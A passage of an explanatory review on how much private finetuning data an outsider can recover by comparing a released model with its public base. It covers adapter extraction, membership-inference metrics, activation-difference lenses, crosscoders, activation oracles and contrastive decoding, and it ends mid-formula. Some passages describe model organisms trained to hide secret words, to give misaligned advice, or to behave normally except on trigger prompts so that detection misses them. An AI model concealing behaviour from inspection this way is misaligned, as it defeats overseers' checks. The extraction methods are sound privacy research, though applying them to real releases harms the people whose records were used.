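# How much private finetuning data leaks from a released model and its public base

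## What a released finetune and its public base let an outsider compare

Finetuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies, hospitals and research groups use it to fit a general model to their own work, and many publish the result. The published model doesn't include the training text as a file, but finetuning changed the numbers inside the model. Since the original model is usually public too, an outsider can compare the two and find every change. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much of the private text leaks.

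Suppose a hospital trains a public model on its doctors' notes and puts the result on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but keeps the notes on its own servers. A stranger downloads both the hospital's model and the public model it came from. Can the stranger tell that the training text was clinical notes, or that it came from a cancer ward? Can they find out that a neighbour was a patient there, and what the doctor wrote?

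*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with real data. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a public model with nine billion parameters, for three passes over 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices. They then prompted it with details that an appointment reminder might show: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the provider and the practice. Of the notes the model generated, 95.9% contained at least one run of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) that exactly matched that patient's records. This figure overstates the harm, because about 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of normal findings. The researchers also chose a severe case by leaving names in the notes and including only patients with a sensitive diagnosis. However,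 they only prompted the finetuned model, while an outsider who downloads both models can also compare them.

### Tokens, logits, activations and weights

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. If token $v$ has logit $z_v$, its probability is

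$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it and computes again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The model's loss on the passage is the average of $-\log p$ over those tokens, so a passage that the model predicts well has a low loss.

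A model turns its input into logits through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms vectors using large matrices of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts. The layers output vectors called activations, one for each layer and token position. Activations change with the input text, while the weights stay fixed.

An outsider with both models can subtract the base model's weights from the finetuned model's to get the weight delta. They can also run the same text through both models and subtract the base model's activations from the finetuned model's to get the activation difference, or do the same with the output logits or probabilities.

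### Why merging an adapter hides nothing

Full finetuning updates all the weights. A cheaper and very popular method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues swap the letters, writing $BA$, and multiply the product by a constant, which one can fold into either matrix. One of the matrices starts at zero, so training begins at the base model and everything in the final $AB$ comes from the finetuning run.

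The pair of small matrices is called an adapter. In one configuration for GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The hospital could publish the adapter alone, or merge it into the weights and publish $W'$. The merged file has the same size and layout as the base, with no separate $A$ and $B$. Merging adds no protection, though, because $W$ is public and an outsider can recover $AB$ by computing $W' - W$. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) gives the same identity as a convenience for combining models.

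The subtraction is exact only up to rounding. Publishers commonly store weights in 16 bits, and one popular 16-bit format keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, so a very small change to a single weight can disappear in the merge. But the rounding errors scatter over the whole matrix, while $AB$ has only $r$ independent directions. Singular value decomposition, the standard tool for finding the main directions in a matrix, should therefore separate most of the adapter from the noise. The outsider recovers the product but not the particular $A$ and $B$ that the hospital trained, since many pairs have the same product. The outsider loses little by this, because the model's behaviour depends only on the product.

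All of this is routine engineering. *PHLoRA* (2025) applies the decomposition to the difference between any finetuned model and its base, including fully finetuned models, and keeps the $r$ largest components, which give the best rank-$r$ approximation of that difference. It needs both sets of weights but no training data. Gauthier-Caron (2024), in *Use MergeKit to Extract LoRA Adapters from any Fine-Tuned Model*, announced the same function in a public toolkit.

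### What the outsider has and lacks

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model, meaning an attacker's aims and means, that fits the hospital well. The outsider has the finetuned model and its base and runs both on their own machines. They know which base it is because the model card, the description that accompanies a published model, usually names it. An adapter is useless without its base, so the publisher of an adapter more or less has to name the base. Leaving the base's name off the card is weak protection, since the outsider can try likely candidates against the release. The outsider took no part in the training, does not have the corpus or know the training settings, and may not even know what field the corpus comes from.

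Some attacks also assume that the outsider knows the training algorithm and the number of steps. To test whether a record such as the neighbour's discharge letter was in the corpus, the outsider must already have the record or something close to it.

The literature separates white-box access, to all weights and activations, from grey-box access, to output probabilities only. The distinction is important when a company sells access to a model it keeps on its own servers, but it hardly matters for published weights, because anyone who has them can compute every probability and so use any grey-box method. One such method is the membership test in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), which needs no training and runs each model once per record. Ran and colleagues argue that the commercial interfaces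 of 2025 returned too little information for grey-box attacks, which would make open weights the natural place to use them.

### Six kinds of leak

"Does it leak?" is too coarse a question, because the outsider can learn quite different things.

| Kind of leak | What the outsider learns | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and format | What the corpus is about and what its texts look like | They are doctors' notes on cancer patients |
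| Specific facts | Single statements that the corpus makes | The ward changed its first-choice drug |
| Composition and size | The mix of material and the rough number of records | A tenth of the notes concern HIV; there are thousands of notes, not millions |
| Usable substitute data | Other texts that train a similar model | Public case reports that do the work of the notes |
| Membership of a record | Whether a given record was in the corpus | The neighbour's letter was among the notes |
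| Text of a record | The wording itself | The letter |

Leaks lower in the table mostly do more harm to individual people, but they do not depend on each other in that order. An outsider can learn the topic of the finetuning data and nothing else. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a model was finetuned on false facts about baking cakes. The activation differences between the finetuned model and its base translated into tokens such as "Culinary", even when the input was unrelated web text. A hospital may not care if people learn that its medical model was finetuned on medical notes, but a firm that finetunes on the plans for an unannounced product would care a good deal.

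In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public web text for a set that would work about as well for finetuning as the hidden data. Such a substitute need not contain any private records, so finding one threatens the commercial value of the hidden data more than anyone's privacy.

Membership reveals only whether a particular record was in the finetuning data, but how much harm that does depends on the data's topic. If an outsider has established that every note comes from an HIV clinic, reliably confirming that a neighbour's letter is among them reveals the neighbour's diagnosis.

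### Why finetuning data is more exposed than pretraining data

Attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a large model's pretraining data often do little better than chance. Ilić and colleagues attribute this to the enormous training sets and the few passes over each text, which leave only a faint trace of any one text. Finetuning sets are far smaller, and developers often train on them for several passes.

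Morris and colleagues note that a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, while the thousands to millions of samples in a finetuning set may come to less than a gigabyte. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), by another group with the same first author, measured how the size of the training set affects membership inference. The group trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on text sets of different sizes and used the loss alone to guess whether a text had been in the training set. Their score was about 96% with the smallest set and 55% with a set nine times as large, where 50% is chance. Their fitted formula predicts chance-level scores on the average pretraining text for most current models, which train on a hundred or more tokens per parameter.

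Repetition increases exposure, and counting training passes misses the repetition within the corpus itself. Doctors, for example, copy old notes into new ones. In Ronaghi and colleagues' clinical study, 37.5% of the copied regions that were both revealing and specific to one patient occurred in more than one of that patient's notes. Three training passes over a corpus include a sentence at least six times if it occurs in more than one note.

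The other major difference is that an outsider can nearly always compare a finetuned model with an earlier one, its base, while for pretraining data there is usually no earlier model to consult. If the finetuned model gives a sentence a high probability, the sentence may have been in the finetuning corpus, or it may be one that any model predicts well, such as "no acute distress" in an examination report. Comparing the two models removes much of this doubt. Both give the stock phrase a high probability, but only the finetuned model gives a high probability to a patient's name next to a rare diagnosis. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) warned that this comparison exposes an organisation's data to anyone who holds both models.

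### Room to memorise is not proof of recovery

These sizes don't by themselves show that the weights contain the corpus, even though the model may have room for it. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random token sequences, which have no general patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter before they were full. At that rate, a nine-billion-parameter model can hold about 4 gigabytes. The billion tokens of clinical notes take up about that much as raw text and much less when compressed.

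But this is a loose upper limit. The small models had no prior training and were trained for a million steps, whereas a hospital's finetune starts from a model that already holds other material and makes a few passes over the notes. On real text, models also learn general patterns, which reveal the style of the notes rather than the contents of any one note. An adapter also has fewer parameters in which to store data. If the same rate held for adapters, which the study did not test, 20 million trained parameters would hold about 9 megabytes, a small part of a large corpus but still thousands of pages.

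A model may not output information as text even when that information is certainly in its weights. In some of their runs, Morris and colleagues could tell training passages from other passages with a score of 0.97, yet when they gave the model the first half of a training passage, it never produced the second half. A model can also complete a passage it wasn't trained on, because the passage is predictable. With large training sets and no duplicates, their models completed training passages about as often as new ones, so the completions were not evidence of memorisation. Morris and colleagues write in the approximation paper that it "remains unknown exactly how much information" about the training data one can extract from weights that are already public.

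### How to read a membership score

Most of the numbers in this field come from membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given record was in the training data. An attack gives each record a score, and the attacker labels every record above a threshold a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

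A common summary is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that AUC is the wrong measure for privacy. Its example is a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. The AUC is barely above 0.5, so the attack looks harmless even though it fully exposes those members. An attack can also beat guessing overall but fail on the examples it is most confident are members. A simple attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members.

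They recommend fixing the FPR at a very low level, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the TPR there. Later studies of language models often use 1% as well. The hospital example shows why the FPR has to be low. Suppose the stranger holds records on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the corpus. At an FPR of 1%, the attack wrongly flags 99 people. Even if it finds half of the members, about two-thirds of the people it flags are not in the corpus. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags about ten.

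*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model finetuned to answer questions about de-identified hospital records. A loss-based attack did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54 and a TPR of 1.46% at an FPR of 1%, where guessing would give 1%. The attack used only the finetuned model's loss, without subtracting the base model's, so the result is weak evidence of how well an outsider with both models could do.

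## Reading the training topic from activation differences

A stranger who downloads the hospital's model and its base doesn't know what to look for. Prompting the model about chemotherapy makes sense only if they already suspect that it was trained on data from a cancer ward. Activation differences can reveal the training topic without such a suspicion, even when both models process unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the study with the cake-baking model, Julian Minder and colleagues call their procedure the Activation Difference Lens. It uses none of the training data and requires no guess about the topic.

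### How the Activation Difference Lens works

The procedure runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, and at each of the first five token positions, it subtracts the base model's activation from the finetuned model's and averages the result over all the samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right).$$

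Here $x_i$ is a sample, $j$ is the position and $N$ is 10,000. One sample may be about football and another about tax law, so the parts of the difference that depend on a particular text mostly average out, leaving a shift that finetuning adds regardless of the input.

This leaves five long vectors, which mean nothing to a human reader. One way to turn them into words is the Logit Lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it had come out of the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and then $W_U$, the matrix that produces the logits:

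$$p = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\right).$$

The reading consists of the most probable tokens. This shortcut skips the later layers, so it assumes that a concept in the middle of the network already points in the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that this may be false because the later layers can still rotate, amplify and mix the information. The paper also tests decoders that estimate what the later layers do to a vector. These decoders improved the readings for some finetunes but not for others.

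Patchscope, the other decoder, uses the finetuned model itself to decode $\bar\delta_j$. The researcher gives the model a short prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark, and overwrites the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The repeating pattern leads the model to predict a token that fits the inserted vector. The result depends heavily on the scale and the example words, so Minder and colleagues try 30 scales, have a language model pick the one with the largest coherent set of tokens, and keep only tokens that appear with three different sets of example words. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

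The last step is steering, in which the researcher adds $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to the finetuned model's activations at every position as it writes. The researcher makes $\alpha$ as large as possible without making the text incoherent. This exaggerates whatever finetuning added. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model produced a pitch for high-growth stocks. Steering can also reveal the form of the training texts, which single tokens can't. For example, the cake-baking model answered the same request with the heading of a baking manual.

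Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model. But these percentages are for the best of the five positions, and the grader that judged relevance knew what the finetuning was about, whereas an outsider would not know the topic or which position was best.

### A blind test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether someone who didn't know the training topic could work it out. They used 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known property so they can test methods for finding it. The organisms came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent described each model's finetuning, and another language model, which was given the correct answer, graded the description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

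| Family | Models | What the finetuning did | Needed for grade 2 | Needed for grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 20 | Planted a set of false facts | The rough topic | Over 75% of the key facts in general terms and at least 25% exactly |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Taught bad medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model behave badly in general | The rough topic, or an odd way of giving advice | The topic, and that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
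| Taboo | 6 | Taught a guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word | A guess in the area of the word | The game and the word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Instilled a preference for cats through lists of numbers | Something about animals | The preference for cats |

The agent received the tokens from both decoders and, for each of 20 prompts, one steered and one ordinary answer. It could also put a few questions of its own to both models. With five questions it reached grade 2 or higher on 91% of the organisms and grade 4 or higher on 30%. With no questions at all it still reached 82% and 24%. The best agent without the differences had the ordinary answers and 50 questions, and it managed 39% and 1%. (The 1% presumably counts single runs, since one organism in 33 is already 3%.)

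The agent's skill explains little of this gap. In a single run with a weaker agent, the figures were 97% and 60% with the activation differences and 12% and 6% without them. Today's agents might still get further by questioning alone than GPT-5 did. Even GPT-5 did well that way on the Taboo models, because those models' replies openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.

Grade 2 requires little detail. In the rubric's example, a model was trained on documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes, and "business strategy" is enough to earn the grade. For the hospital's model, the equivalent would be "medicine", which is probably on the model card anyway.

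Grade 4 matters more because, for the synthetic-document models, it requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. But these facts were unusually easy to find because each corpus had 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens, all written to reinforce the same handful of claims. In a hospital's notes, only template text and the ward's routines recur nearly that often. The agent's success is therefore evidence that statements repeated throughout a corpus can leak, such as a ward's first-choice drug, but not that the lens can find a diagnosis that appears in three notes about one patient.

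### Why the topic appears on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely whatever the input. Training doesn't penalise this, because the corpus contains no text on other subjects.

They tested the idea by removing the shift and leaving everything else that finetuning had changed. Let $P = \bar\delta\bar\delta^\top/\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2$, the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying along $\bar\delta$. The researchers ran both models on the same text and, at the middle layer, replaced that part of the finetuned model's activation with the base model's:

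$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}.$$

If the explanation is right, the swap should raise the loss on the finetuning corpus, where a constant bias towards the topic improves predictions, and lower it on ordinary web text, where the bias makes predictions worse.

The loss on the finetuning corpus rose clearly in all three models. On web text it fell for a Qwen and a Llama model, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma3 1B. As a control, the researchers swapped in the base model's values along other directions, each the difference between two of the base model's activations at random positions in chat data. These swaps had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models but did more damage in Gemma. The researchers conclude that finetuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the base model's values along any direction disrupts it. Gemma's small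 rise on web text was about the size of this general damage, so the experiment can't show whether the shift helps or hurts Gemma on web text. On the finetuning corpus, Gemma's loss still rose far more than in the control.

The experiment supports the overfitting account for two of the three models, and only for synthetic-document finetunes, whose training texts are extremely uniform. Training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text also weakened the trace, which is consistent with overfitting. LoRA is not the cause, because full finetuning left a slightly stronger trace. In the fully finetuned Gemma model, the trace was so strong that relevant tokens could be read from the model's own activations without subtracting the base model's, so concealing the base model would not hide the topic in such a case.

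The same kind of shift appears in vision-language models. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) measures it by feeding them blank, shuffled or pure-noise images. These images contain nothing coherent to recognise, so the average difference between the finetuned and base models comes almost entirely from the constant shift.

The middle layer is a compromise because steering works best there but the decoded tokens become more relevant in deeper layers and are most relevant in the last one. The last layer is one step away from the logits, which methods such as *Diff Mining* (2026) compare directly.

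### Broader training leaves a fainter trace

Most real finetuning is less uniform than 40,000 documents about the same false facts. To test the other extreme, Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their pretrained base models. Chat training covers a huge range of subjects, and it left no clear trace except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, including phrases meaning "under the condition" and "on this basis". The developers had not released their training data, so the researchers used a different chat dataset as a stand-in and may have missed a weak trace.

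They also examined three versions of a small vision-language model that another group had trained on biomedical images, food and remote sensing. The training examples resembled one another much less than the synthetic documents did. The decoded tokens showed almost nothing, and steering had a small effect. Even so, an agent that used the activation differences without asking any questions clearly outperformed one that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences.

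Letting the agent ask five questions made its descriptions worse. It could send only text, so it described imaginary pictures to the models and lost track of what it had already found. A much simpler prompt, found by hand, often worked. Given "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, the base model usually refused, while the finetuned model often described the kind of picture it had trained on. An outsider should probably try prompts like this before any mathematical analysis.

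A hospital's notes would fall somewhere between these cases, but exactly where is a guess. Notes from many specialties, written in many styles, are probably closer to the domain models. Notes from a single clinic that uses one template are closer to the synthetic documents, and their topic also reveals the most about each patient.

A trained classifier may detect traces of the training topic that are too faint to show up in a list of tokens. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes classifiers that are trained on finetunes with known domains and then predict the domains of finetunes on unseen datasets. Some of them use activation features. One that used only generated text was right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Grouping the finetunes without labels did not work. The paper's explanation is that the domain is present in the measurements but is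 not their main source of variation. To use this method, an outsider would first have to collect or train a set of labelled finetunes.

Broad training doesn't hide a narrow finetune that follows it. Suppose the hospital started from a chat model, but the stranger compares the release with the pretrained model that preceded it. The difference then contains all of the chat training as well as the hospital's. Minder and colleagues tried this with five sets of false facts on two models. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly, so an outsider who picks the wrong ancestor loses little. The experiment did not test what happens when an organisation finetunes on private data first and trains broadly afterwards.

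The lens also detects only the changes from finetuning that appear when the model processes ordinary text. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained models to behave like their base on normal prompts and differently on special ones, the hidden topic ranked much lower in the lens's lists.

### Crosscoders

An average difference lumps together everything that finetuning changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions for two models at once and describes each pair of activations as a combination of a few entries:

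$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = W_{\text{base}}\,z, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = W_{\text{ft}}\,z.$$

Each number in the list $z$ is how strongly one entry is active, and nearly all of them are zero. Both models share $z$, but each has its own matrix of directions, $W_{\text{ft}}$ for the finetuned model and $W_{\text{base}}$ for the base model, with one column per entry. If an entry's column is long in $W_{\text{ft}}$ and short in $W_{\text{base}}$, the entry represents something that the finetuned model has and the base model mostly lacks. A researcher can look up which texts activate that entry most, or steer with it.

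Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow finetuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trace the failure to the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction of both models' activations. Most of what there is to reconstruct is common to both models. A small shift that appears rarely contributes little, so the few active entries go to shared material. Their version adds a penalty for getting the difference wrong:

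$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z \right\rVert^2.$$

They reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared material and exempt those entries from this penalty, so only the remaining entries can account for the difference. They also have each model answer general prompts and feed the answers to both models, which brings out the effects of finetuning without having to guess the topic.

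The researchers counted a success when steering with an entry changed the model's behaviour and the texts that activated that entry matched the finetuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten finetuned models they tried, and the best older variant succeeded on six. For the cake-baking model, the texts that activated the main entry featured "450", the false oven temperature from the training documents. The models trained on bad advice yielded separate entries for harmful advice and for refusing requests, which a single average vector would have blended.

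To check for false positives, the researchers also compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. The relative length of the columns, which is 0.5 for a perfectly shared entry, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences.

Delta-Crosscoder identified the finetuning about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and bad advice, equally well on Taboo, and worse on the cat preference. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used the lens's best published scores instead of rerunning it. By default, they also trained the crosscoder partly on the finetuning data, which an outsider wouldn't have. They report that leaving this data out made no qualitative difference, but the texts they showed the grader may have included pieces of it. Training also took about 200 million tokens, far more than the lens needs.

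### Models that describe activations in words

Someone still has to interpret a list of tokens. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks, with about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about the instructions a model had received, classifying texts and predicting the words around an activation. To ask a question, the researcher writes a prompt with placeholder tokens and adds the activations at those positions. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

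The oracles learned only from the original model's activations, yet they also work on finetuned versions of it. An outsider could therefore train one oracle for a popular base and use it on every finetune of that base. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the activation differences from six models finetuned on bad advice. Half of the training data for these models was ordinary chat, which weakens the trace of the bad advice. Agents using either the oracle's answers or the Activation Difference Lens averaged grade 2, enough to name the domain. The lens needed about 100 trial generations to set the steering strength, while the oracle needed only one fixed question.

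The oracles also named the secret word in Taboo models 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. This test was harder than the 33-model test because 90% of the models' training data was general chat. The training data includes hints about the secret word but never the word itself, so activations can reveal information that is only implied in the data. A clinic that deletes "HIV" from its notes but leaves the drug names may therefore not have hidden the diagnosis.

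For facts about individual people, asking the model directly worked better than using the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues finetuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, with 500 texts about each. The oracle saw activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and had to state a fact such as their favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered correctly over 80% of the time when the researchers asked them open-ended questions. An outsider looking for facts about someone therefore gains little from an oracle if the model will answer the question. The test also used more texts per person than many real datasets would contain, since few patients, for example, appear in 500 notes.

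In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both are rewarded in training when the rebuilt version is close to the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied existing autoencoders to the differences between the activations of Taboo models and those of their originals. For most of the models, the description contained the secret word. The most informative positions were in the fixed text that opens every conversation, before the user's prompt, so the finetuned model did not have to generate any tokens. On models finetuned on bad advice, the method did better than plain questioning but worse than the best comparison methods. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)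 reports a more modest result for activations from the finetuned model alone, with the secret word appearing in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions across twelve Taboo models.

Fluent answers are easy to over-trust, and Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence oracles express in words tends to be too high, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in the original training data and proposes a better mix. Using random web pages as input makes it less of a concern that the describing model simply reconstructs the other model's input, because a description that mentions oncology can't have copied it from an article about football.

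A more serious problem for privacy is that the describing model has knowledge of its own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that such models, when asked what another model knows, often report what they learned in their own training. Given the hospital model's activations, the describing model might report a chemotherapy schedule that it had read in a public textbook. The outsider can catch some of these errors by also giving it the base model's activations on the same text. If it gives the same answer for both models, that answer is not evidence of what the hospital's notes contain.

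## Recovering phrases and facts from differences in next-token probabilities

Differences in next-token probabilities are easier to interpret than activation differences because they already correspond to words. If the hospital's model is far more likely than its base to write "cisplatin" after "started on", an outsider can see that directly. They can also generate text using both models, favouring at each step the words that finetuning made more likely. In tests on models with planted facts, this produced drug names, vote counts and oven temperatures, which reveal much more than the topic of the finetuning data. It is less clear whether this method would recover a sentence that appears only once in the data.

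### Scoring a phrase with two models

In their 2020 study of model updates, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues defined a differential score, which adds up how much the probability of each token in a phrase rose:

$$DS(t_1 \ldots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,p_{\text{ft}}(t_i \mid t_{<i}) - p_{\text{base}}(t_i \mid t_{<i})\,\right].$$

Here $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $t_i$. A five-token phrase can score at most 5, which would require every token's probability to rise from 0 to 1. A relative version divides each rise by the base model's probability, so it favours words to which the base model gave a low probability. A surname whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 0.001 to the plain score and 999 to the relative one.

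A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ five-word phrases, which is too many to score. The researchers therefore used beam search, which keeps a list of promising beginnings, extends each one with every word in the vocabulary, and keeps only the best-scoring results for the next step. This is quick, but it loses any phrase whose first words score too low to stay on the list.

Researchers trained a small language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the messages and never in the comments. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search that compared the two models ranked this phrase second. A search that used only the retrained model did not rank it in the top 10,000, and ranked it in the top 100 only when given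 the longer prompt "Turkey searched an".

But the outsider had to supply the word "Turkey". Without it, the search missed the phrase, even though the phrase scored higher than all but seven of the results the search returned. Rarer phrases needed longer prompts. "Israel allows freedom of religion" occurred three times, and the search ranked it 56th when given the first three words and 1st when given the first four. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands" occurred twice and reached the top few only when the search was given every word but the last. Much of the difficulty comes from common words. Both models predict "the" about equally well, so it adds almost nothing to the score, and the search drops the phrase at that point.

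Some of the highest-scoring phrases were not in the messages. For example, the nearest real text to "Saudi troops surrounded village" was "our troops surrounded village". An outsider who sees only the list can't tell such blends from real quotations. If the finetuning data were hospital notes, a blend could attach one patient's diagnosis to another patient's name.

These experiments are dated. They used recurrent networks and a four-layer transformer with vocabularies of 10,000 to 20,000 words, and none of the models had been pretrained on web-scale text. Two findings still seem relevant to modern finetuning. Continuing to train an existing model on only the new messages exposed them more than retraining on all the data. The phrase "Center for Policy Research", which appeared 93 times, mostly in email signatures, had a relative score of 277 after continued training and 100 after retraining.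 Phrases made of rare words were also easier to extract than phrases made of common ones, and clinical notes contain many rare words, such as surnames and drug names.

### From short phrases to generated passages

Isonuma and Titov (2025), in *What's New in My Data?*, applied the comparison to pretrained models with one and three billion parameters. Instead of searching for short phrases, they generated whole passages. Their method, Contrastive Generative Exploration, samples each token according to the difference

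$$\log p_{\text{ft}}(v) - \log p_{\text{base}}(v).$$

Scoring tokens only by their relative increase in probability after finetuning produces gibberish. A token that rises from one chance in a billion to one in a million gets a huge score, even though it would make no sense in the sentence. The method therefore discards every token whose probability under the finetuned model is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This plausibility cut-off comes from earlier work on improving generated text.

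The researchers built finetuning sets of 100,000 texts, mostly the kind of English the models had already been trained on. In one set, ten other languages made up 1% each. The table shows the results for that set, based on 100 generated texts.

| Model and method | Texts in another language | Languages found, out of ten (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary sampling | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1B, contrastive generation | 53% | 4.3 |
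| 3B, ordinary sampling | 28% | 6.5 |
| 3B, contrastive generation | 99% | 5.5 |
| 3B, iterative version | 18% | 8.2 |

Contrastive generation found the unusual material far more often, but it repeatedly produced the same few languages. To reduce this repetition, the iterative version trains the base model on each generated text before producing the next, so that earlier output no longer counts as new. It found more languages, but most of its output was ordinary English.

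Contrastive generation did worse than ordinary sampling when the hidden material was source code. With the larger model, 31% of contrastive texts contained code, compared with 56% of ordinary samples. But it worked on very rare material. One set of 100,000 records included 100 toxic texts, ten about each of ten minority groups. With the larger model, 78% of contrastive texts were toxic, compared with 33% of ordinary samples. A hundred unusual records in a set that size can therefore reveal that their kind is present. The study did not test whether the generated texts matched any of the hundred.

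Isonuma and Titov also give a reason why high-scoring text should resemble the corpus. If finetuning changed the weights $\theta$ only a little, then for a passage $x$

$$\log p_{\text{ft}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x) \approx (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

The first factor is the weight delta, and the second is the direction in which training the base model on $x$ would move the weights. A passage scores highly when training on it would push the weights the way finetuning did. Many passages outside the corpus can also score highly, since any well-written oncology note would push the weights in roughly the same direction.

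### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) tried to recover specific facts. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, differs from Isonuma and Titov's mainly in how the text starts and in how much weight it gives the finetuned model's own next-token probabilities.

Chat models take conversations in a fixed format, with markers around each turn. In that format, they tend to answer helpfully and stay on the subject. Brzozowski and colleagues leave the format out and give the model bare text, which it continues like a document. They use five starting texts: an empty string, "The", "In", "A" and "It". After "The", the base model gives no continuation a high probability, so even a small shift from finetuning can determine the subject, and the outsider doesn't need to guess a topic first. The method generates ten passages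 of up to 300 tokens from each start, 50 in all.

At every step, each candidate token $v$ gets the score

$$s(v) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(v) - \beta \log p_{\text{base}}(v),$$

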